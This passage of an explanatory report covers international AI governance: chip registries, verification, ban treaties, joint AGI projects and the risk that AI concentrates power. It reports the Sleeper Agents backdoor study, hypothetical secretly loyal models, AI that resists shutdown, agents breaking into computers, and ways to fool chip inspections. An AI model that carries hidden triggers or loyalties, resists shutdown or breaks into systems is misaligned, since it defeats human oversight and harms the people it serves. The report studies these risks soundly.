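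Chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each item on a suppliers' list of controlled nuclear-related goods, but only one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips. The agreement would begin with a registry giving every advanced chip a unique number. Governments would then record each sale and audit owners at random, and manufacturers would later build controls into the chips.

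The offer of chips will persuade China only if it wants to buy them. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could get under an American export licence, while China tried to develop its own. If China succeeds, offering or withholding American chips will no longer work as a reward or penalty under the agreement. China also has reason to distrust a system that depends on American suppliers. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

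The nuclear treaty's inequality has caused lasting resentment. India never joined, partly because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. A chip agreement that let American companies continue to build frontier models under light supervision would invite the same complaint. Part of Belfield's answer is to let American allies share in a joint development project, but that would do nothing for China.

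### How the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling nuclear weapons. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the system was working.

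The two sides disagreed about vetoes. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union could usually expect to be outvoted at the UN, so without a veto it would have had to trust its rivals to judge it fairly.

Each government also wanted the other to give up its main protection first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and discuss inspection afterwards. Baruch's plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that kept him from having one.

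An AI treaty could fail in the same ways. If American companies stopped training before China opened its data centres, China could use the time to catch up. If China opened its data centres first, the United States might learn their weaknesses and keep training. Small simultaneous steps would reduce the risk. Each country could register a tenth of its chips, let the other check them, and register more only if the results were satisfactory, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated. But a government that expects superintelligence within two years may think this process would take too long.

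### What inspectors could check

| Task | What already works | What people have only proposed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Manufacturers' sales records; counts at declared sites | An international registry; built-in location checks | Smuggling, secret factories and chips sold before the registry began |
| Finding data centres | Satellite images of the largest sites | Routine reports on how owners use their chips | Many small sites |
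| Checking a training run | Experiments by researchers | Chips that keep a trustworthy record of their work | Tampering, false records and new training methods |
| On-site inspection | Nuclear, chemical and missile inspections | Inspections of a rival's data centres | Refusal of access, or sites the inspectors don't know about |

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching the diversion. To catch a diversion a tenth as large with the same confidence, they would need to check about 3,000. But sampling works only for chips in the registry. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers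 brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

A chip could help to prove where it is by answering a coded message from a trusted computer, which times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. However, an owner who extracted the chip's secret code could have another machine answer for it. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, but customers choose whether to install it.

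The largest data centres are hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much power as a small city. A site with 10,000 of the chips would be harder to spot, because it would need only about 14 megawatts and could look like thousands of other data centres from above.

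Those 10,000 chips matter more as algorithms improve. They would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed every eight months, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 36 days. Yet they would be less than 0.1% of the world's AI chips. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years, and gives this as a reason to act quickly.

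Inspectors who know that a data centre exists must still find out what it is being used for. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally record the state of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a coded fingerprint of each record, which would expose any later change to the record but reveal nothing about the model. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of training of their choice to check whether one recorded state led to the next. Nobody has shown that this works on a frontier model when the owner wants to cheat. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder, because much of the computing consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

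Other methods would prevent forbidden training instead of detecting it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes coded links that limit how many chips can work together, and chips that stop working unless they receive a fresh licence. Both sides would have to trust that neither had built a back door into the hardware. The paper lists protection against tampering by a state and the privacy of chip owners among the unsolved problems. Chips with these controls would take years to design and produce, and older chips would still lack them.

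On-site inspection has the best record. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside each other's missile factories, checking what came through the gates. A data centre is harder to inspect because its output is information, and an inspector who can examine a model closely might also be able to steal it. Governments would have to agree on equipment that gives inspectors reliable results without exposing the model's weights.

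The biological weapons ban of 1972 shows how a ban can be broken when cheating needs little space. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union violated it for years with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Inspectors could probably catch a serious AGI violation if AGI continues to need enormous data centres, but they would depend mostly on spies and informants if a few thousand chips in an ordinary building became enough.

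### The case for a ban

Unlike supporters of the schemes above, supporters of prohibition do not think inspectors can make superintelligence safe enough to build. Miotti argues that engineers cannot explain how their models work and that no known method would keep humans in control of a system far more capable than humans. On this view, it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first, because every government would lose power to it. If so, every government has a selfish reason to want a ban.

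Miotti also cites the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 as evidence that such agreements work. This is weak evidence, because fear of retaliation also discourages nuclear attacks, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. But the nuclear treaty probably helped prevent many more countries from building them.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published the most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs, down to 10^22 operations. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s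 and keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as many operations as the cap, so nobody could lawfully repeat that run. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about five years to reach the cap. But at the recent rate of algorithmic progress, 10^24 operations would by then achieve what takes about 180 times as many today. The draft therefore allows the coalition to lower the limits, and it would ban research into more efficient training. The ban would make the treaty more effective, but governments would have to police what scientists studied and published.

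The MIRI draft would end the halt when AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk, but nobody can yet specify a test that would prove this. MIRI acknowledges that governments lack the political will to adopt the draft.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the leading American bill for a ban. It would make superintelligence permanently illegal and stop the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial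 superintelligence* (2026).

The bill could ban AGI as well as superintelligence, depending on how its definition is worded. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

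Crowell & Moring give another description of the definition, listing the abilities to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers in July might already be illegal. Developers facing dissolution and engineers facing up to 20 years in prison would need a much clearer definition.

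The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end when the department was running and its rules were in place, regardless of the evidence about safety. An administration could end the pause sooner by quickly approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the department understaffed. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, Congress would still have to change the law to lift the permanent ban before anyone could build it.

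The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence, but the pause would not depend on whether they joined. This is its biggest difference from the MIRI draft, and the point on which the race argument is strongest. Supporters reply that the United States could negotiate more credibly after stopping its own companies. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while the government negotiates a deal with China, according to Common Dreams. Opponents can answer that a country that makes its main concession first has less to bargain with.

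A ban would also harm people who might have benefited from superintelligence. Optimists expect it to cure diseases and make discoveries that might take humans centuries, if humans made them at all. Supporters of a ban can reply that existing models would still be useful and that a delayed cure is better than extinction. The strength of this reply depends on the probability of catastrophe. Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Other critics think the debate is about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger comes from the people who control today's AI.

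Pausing could also make a later accident worse. If companies kept buying chips during a ban, whoever resumed training afterwards could make a sudden jump in capability, without smaller steps that others had time to study. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting chip production, though that would also raise the cost of existing AI services. A country that refused to join would pose a harder problem. Miotti would respond with sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation, while the MIRI draft goes as far as disabling the country's AI facilities. Disabling a nuclear power's facilities could start the kind of war the treaty was supposed to prevent.

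A ban has broader support than the bill's prospects suggest. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a ban in 2025. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have asked for binding limits. Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a bill in the next Congress that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring. But Trump could veto any of these bills, and no government has proposed an international ban that the United States and China are both willing to discuss.

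### What the United Nations and the two powers have agreed

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, but neither can give developers orders, inspect their laboratories, demand their records or limit their training runs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American opposition. They summarise the evidence in a yearly report but may not prescribe policy or consider military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

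The panel could still help by giving rival governments a shared account of the risks, since each would otherwise rely on its own experts. The Security Council is the only UN body that could order countries to stop, but both the United States and China can veto its decisions. Chesterman writes that when the UN discussed institutions for AI at a summit in 2024, there was neither the will nor the money for anything ambitious. He thinks that major new institutions usually follow a crisis, as the UN itself followed the Second World War. If he is right, an inspectorate is unlikely to be in place before an AI disaster.

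The United States and China have made more progress through direct talks. They agreed in May 2026 to resume discussing AI safety, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) confirm that both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents at the end of that month.

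Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The US has no such general federal requirement. The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

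Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower written commitment that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remained under human control. He did not mention limits on training or inspections of data centres.

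McGuire thinks the current relationship may not allow much more than these modest results, though he expects talks to help each side understand the risks. A working incident channel would give the two governments some practice in sharing unwelcome information, which they would also have to do under any inspectorate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

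## Several governments build AGI together

In a joint project, several governments would build AGI themselves, or hire companies to build it, and share control of the result. An international inspectorate would check what others build, and a country could support either body without the other. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for an institution under the UN to set standards for frontier models and help verify compliance, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They did not ask it to build a model. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, describes a plan with both bodies, in which an agency would monitor how countries use their chips and a single international facility would do all frontier training.

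People use the slogan "a CERN for AI" both for bodies that would test models and for bodies that would build them, which confuses the debate. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects under that name.

Supporters of building AGI jointly want to end the race between developers and give more countries a say. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Most other governments can expect to buy AGI without having any say in its development.

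### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, by treaty in 1954. Its member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that CERN's legal immunities and direct government funding protect it from political pressure. CERN's treaty requires it to publish its results and avoid military work, but an AGI laboratory would have some results that it could not safely publish. It would also have a very valuable product, while CERN has nothing to sell.

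Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, was closer to a business. Its members invested in the satellites, paid to use them and earned a return. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to do the engineering. Each member's share of the votes matched its share of the investment, which negotiators had based on the country's expected use. The 1964 founding agreement, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada 3.75%. Fourteen smaller investors, including Australia with 2.75% and Japan with 2%, shared the rest.

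The United States held a majority of the votes but could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed its votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members remained deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could meet without European support. New members could take no more than 17% of the shares in total, which kept the American share above half.

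American control declined after the members negotiated a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, and by 1979 COMSAT no longer managed the system. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) considers the early Intelsat consortium a success. It took two years to negotiate and covered every continent by 1969. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it wanted to win influence in poorer countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It agreed to a weaker position later in exchange for control of the early decisions, partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. That expectation is the least reassuring part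 of the comparison, because a country that expects AGI to increase its lead has less reason to promise to share power later or to keep that promise.

### Forethought's design

The most concrete plan for a joint project is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. The paper includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". It tentatively favours such a project over the alternatives, but says many of the details are probably wrong.

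The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Taiwan could too, but would not be a founder because its presence might keep China away. Excluding Taiwan as a founder is a major concession, since its company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips.

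| Shareholder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These would include which company to hire, the limits on how a model behaves, when to deploy it and whether to publish its weights. Approving a training run is not on the list, so the United States could start one without any ally's consent, as long as it followed a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes.

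The allies' influence depends on whether major decisions need the agreement of six founders. The proposal requires this, but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and the shares reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes, the founders would hold all 67 voting shares. The United States would have 52 of them, or 78%, and under the treaty could make every major decision alone. The allies would need to insist on the six-founder requirement to prevent this.

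Existing companies would do the research under contract. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. It proposes that governments pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. The project would own the models, but could transfer the commercial rights to a company by a two-thirds vote. Companies could also buy shares and receive profits.

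The project would have a near-monopoly on AGI. Members would allow training runs above 10^27 operations only with the project's approval and with checks that the model could not do much AI research by itself. Companies could still train smaller models. The threshold is ten times the usual American one, and the project could change it as algorithms improved.

Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that all the founders' leaders could use. If technically possible, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would protect a stored copy well. But a computer has to use the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a working data centre might not need the other founders' parts. The kill switches are meant for that situation,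 but they would have to work before the government's engineers disabled them.

Members would share profits in proportion to their investment and could buy advanced chips. Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they avoided unauthorised frontier training and did not attack members. Those in good standing would get limited access to the models, part of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The others would lose all AI-related trade.

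Countries in good standing would split half of their 10% equally and the other half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $263 million plus $6 per inhabitant. Kenya, with about 57 million people, would get roughly $610 million, or $11 a person. The United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 a person. Forethought acknowledges that its proposed founding group is unjust to most of the world but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any international control.

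### How a weighted vote works

Suppose five countries own a project and must decide whether to approve a training run. Country A has 52 votes, B has 18, C has 14, D has 10 and E has 6.

| Countries in favour | Votes | Simple majority (more than 50) | Two-thirds (at least 66.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | Approved | Rejected |
| A and C | 66 | Approved | Rejected |
| A and B | 70 | Approved | Approved |
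| A, D and E | 68 | Approved | Approved |
| B, C, D and E | 48 | Rejected | Rejected |

Under a simple majority, A decides alone. Under the two-thirds rule, A needs either B or any two of C, D and E. E therefore has as much influence as C, even though C invested more than twice as much. If the project also required two-thirds of the countries to agree, four of the five would have to vote yes, and A and B could no longer approve the run by themselves.

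Now suppose the members cap A's share at 40, as Intelsat did, and B, C, D and E have 22, 18, 12 and 8. Under a simple majority, B, C and D could approve the run against A's wishes with 52 votes. A two-thirds rule would protect A as well as the small members, because the other four together have only 60 votes and could not approve the run without A.

The same rule could make a project reckless if members needed two-thirds of the votes to stop a training run that had already begun, because any country with more than a third of the votes could keep it going. A safer rule would require a new two-thirds vote at each stage of training and halt the run automatically if the vote failed.

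### A partnership that grows, or one global laboratory

Belfield proposes a US-led public-private partnership with American allies, starting with a pilot project. If the pilot worked, governments would gradually invest more and then merge the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Agreements with adversaries would come last. The governments would risk less at the start than under Forethought's plan, and they could learn whether their officials and the companies' engineers worked well together. But the companies would keep racing each other until the partnership absorbed them, and the race with China would continue until the final phase.

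Part of Belfield's case for a joint project was that frontier training would become too expensive for almost any company. That part looks weaker than it did in 2024, given how much the largest technology companies now spend. Belfield also argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and secure than one run by a technology company or a single state, and this argument does not depend on who can afford the chips.

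Other proposals would put all frontier development in one global laboratory. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* takes the Baruch Plan of 1946 as its model. A laboratory that included both the United States and China would remove the main reason to race. It would need the same inspections as an international limit on training, because a secret national project could overtake it. Some critics fear that it would become a world government. Forethought thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the one it proposes, but less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

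### Speed, theft and China

Committees of governments are often slow, and Forethought lists bureaucracy among its main worries. A slow project might fall behind its competitors or manage a dangerous model badly. Intelsat's founders saved time by starting with a small group and postponing the hardest questions. Even so, they needed two years, and the best American models are only about seven months ahead of the Chinese ones. Companies would keep building during the negotiations unless the governments also agreed on a temporary halt.

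More members would also give spies more places to steal the model from. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance a year of having the model stolen, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%. Splitting the weights would help, because a thief would need six of the nine parts. The project would also replace several private laboratories that are targets today. Whether it would be more secure than those laboratories depends mostly on the sites where the complete model runs, and Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with an international staff could protect them.

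China might see an American-led monopoly as a threat and speed up its own work. Forethought's proposal would offer China shares, profits and trade in return for giving up frontier training. But even if China bought everything on offer, it would have 23% against the American 52%. It could block a major decision with the other founders, but could not pass one without American support. A Chinese government that believed its developers could catch up would probably refuse. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival AGI project could be far more dangerous, even if it was smaller.

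### Bringing in the companies

Intelsat is a poor guide to dealing with companies that already lead the field. In the 1960s, the American government owned the rockets needed to launch a satellite, and AT&T had planned its own satellite network but had not built it. Congress gave the work to COMSAT instead and reserved half of COMSAT's shares for AT&T and other communications companies. Today's AI developers already have the models, the customers and most of the chips, so they would be giving up an existing business.

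Shares and contracts could persuade some developers to agree. A company that wanted to slow down but feared its competitors might also welcome a project that bound them all. Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating "in a scientific way" as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Developers without a contract would have much less reason to agree. Governments could compensate them or hire every developer, though hiring them all would make the project larger and harder to manage.

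In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the researcher Miles Brundage blames the lack of progress mainly on the lack of a detailed plan that suits both the companies and their governments. Forethought has supplied many of the details, but it explains much more about why the United States might join than about why a company would accept a limit on its most valuable research.

### What could persuade the United States

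A share of the profits would probably not be enough to persuade the United States to join. Even if the joint project were certain to succeed, the United States would receive only 52% of the gains. A president who thought American companies had a 60% chance of winning everything would expect more from going alone, at least before counting costs and risks. The other founders would have to offer something the United States could not easily get by itself, or convince it that going alone was more dangerous than it looked.

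These countries' strongest offer is their place in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Their governments could guarantee that the project is supplied first, or threaten to withhold supplies. Withholding supplies would hurt their own companies and work slowly, because existing machines and chips would keep running. Several of these countries also depend on the American military for their defence, so the American government could make threats in return.

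Capital is a weaker incentive for the United States. In a project that cost $1 trillion, the eight other founders would contribute $150 billion and the United States $520 billion. American investors are already funding AI development without requiring that money from taxpayers. The allies could offer more by letting their best researchers join, or by opening their markets to the project's products and closing them to its competitors.

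Security guarantees would matter most if leaders believed that superintelligence was close. The allies could help protect the chip supply chain from attack, and every member could promise not to use the technology against the others. Forethought also thinks some countries might threaten much harsher measures, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, if the United States tried to build AGI alone. It considers a joint project more likely if American leaders come to expect very rapid progress in AI, but does not think it more likely than not that they will.

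### What governments had started by December 2026

No government had publicly committed to a joint AGI project with the United States. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" for scientific discovery, give researchers more computing power and find new ways to fund research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Its announced aims did not include building a shared model.

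Countries without a leading developer have been considering a project of their own. Public AI (2025) promotes an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker. Airbus now outsells Boeing, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that such countries share the first, most expensive stage of training and then specialise in areas where size matters less, such as reliable AI for industry. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind private companies unless they paused.

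On 2 December, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, the closest project so far to a CERN for AI. A consortium of states will own its nonprofit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, and other countries may join. The laboratory will study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science. It is due to open in the second quarter of 2027 and is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The announced plan would not stop companies from building AGI themselves.

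The laboratory's resources are small for frontier work. Its first phase is worth just over €1 billion, about what Amazon spends on capital projects every two days. That includes €800 million over five years from private partners, some of it in computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a competitive European project would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's two-chip GB200 units, or about 400,000 chips.

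## Which arrangement best prevents abuse of power

A joint project, a national project and a private company would each put somebody in charge of systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and scientists. Some people most fear abuse by a company with more power than governments, and others by a government that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how an AI company's small lead could become a large one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The police and the army might then have to rely on the leading company's models for protection, even against those same models. The company could also keep its best model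 to itself and use it to develop weapons.

The East India Company, a British trading firm, became a ruler. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* describes how it acquired an army, waged wars, collected taxes and governed territory. But it never overpowered the British government. Parliament began to regulate the company's rule in India in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. This history offers some reassurance to people in an AI developer's home country, but much less to people elsewhere.

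The fear of the state starts from the fact that governments depend on soldiers and police to use force, officials to run things and workers to pay taxes, as Dean Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers*, a personal essay he wrote after joining OpenAI. With autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres, a government could do without most of these people, and the public would have little left to bargain with.

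People could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes organisations that replace people one job at a time because machines do the work better, while organisations that refuse fall behind. Companies that grow rich this way can then influence politics and culture to allow more automation. Oil states are a partial precedent, since governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less democratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions may survive if they are already in place.

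### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the best-known account of a deliberate seizure of power using AI. It describes three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

AI could replace the people whose refusal to follow orders now limits a leader's power. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders and soldiers held back, lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. A force of robots that obeyed only the president might have cleared the building.

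A developer could also train a model that passed every test but was secretly loyal to one person, and that model could transfer its loyalty to the models it helped create. An army might eventually adopt one of them. Nobody has shown this on such a scale, but Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple version in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

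Finally, a few people could get exclusive access to the best models. They would have the equivalent of a vast expert staff for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, while their opponents had only older systems.

| | Head of a company | Head of government | Consortium of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing people who might refuse | Can automate the company's staff, but starts without an army or police force | Already commands soldiers and officials, and could automate their jobs one by one | Has no army of its own, but each member could automate its own forces |
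| Building in hidden loyalties | Controls the training and chooses who may inspect it | Needs a developer's help, or ownership of one | Members can inspect each other's work, unless one contractor or country controls the training |
| Getting exclusive access | Can keep a model inside the company | Can classify a model or reserve it for chosen agencies | Members can insist on equal access, but the host country could seize the computers |

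The head of an AI company does not command police or armed forces, and a head of government usually does not control how the AI is trained. An alliance between them would have both powers, and a state that owned the developer would have both without an ally. This is the main reason to worry about nationalisation, and it also applies when a state controls a developer informally through contracts and threats.

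The pseudonymous *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Heads of government play a part in most of that 23%. In the two likeliest routes, an autocratic country takes the lead in AI from democratic ones, or an elected leader joins forces with a top developer. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8%, because the company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it. These numbers rest largely on gut feeling, so the ranking of routes is more useful than the percentages.

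### From an AGI project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds AGI first might govern the world without having planned to. The project's leaders would decide what rules the AGI followed and who could change them. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force the project to share its power, though it might choose to.

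A company would be the wrong institution to control AGI that confers political power. Corporate governance is "not designed to govern political power" and nobody has tested it in that role, whereas democracies at least have experience of limiting rulers. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once AGI made its cooperation unnecessary. If the board did keep control, ultimate power would belong to the largest shareholders, who at several developers are the founders.

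However, Forethought also considers a company the kind of project least likely to become a world government, for the same reason as nonplus. Part of its argument against private development is therefore that officials who saw a company becoming too powerful would take it over in a hurry, creating a national project without allies or carefully designed checks.

It favors a coalition of democracies because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country's votes would be fixed, so none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary because people might design a better one later.

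The paper gives three reasons for preferring such a coalition to a global democracy. The United States would have to give up so much power to a global body that it might build AGI alone. A global body might also be more likely to turn authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. And the gain from including everyone may be fairly small, since moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. That comparison plays down the exclusion of most of humanity, which the people left out would probably object to. The paper acknowledges that their governments might steal the model or attack, so it proposes offering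 them the same kind of benefits and promises as the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI".

All of this depends on very fast progress inside a single project. Forethought does not know how fast or concentrated progress will be, and says it holds its conclusions weakly. If competitors caught up within months, the first project would have a valuable product but not the power to govern the world.

*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, argues that good intentions are not enough, because people who live at the mercy of a kind master are still not free, and powerful people escape the social pressure that makes most of us behave well. It argues that an international coalition would be better than one company or country, but still partly illegitimate without the consent of its citizens, which would be hard to obtain during a rapid transition.

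### The case for keeping the models out of the state's hands

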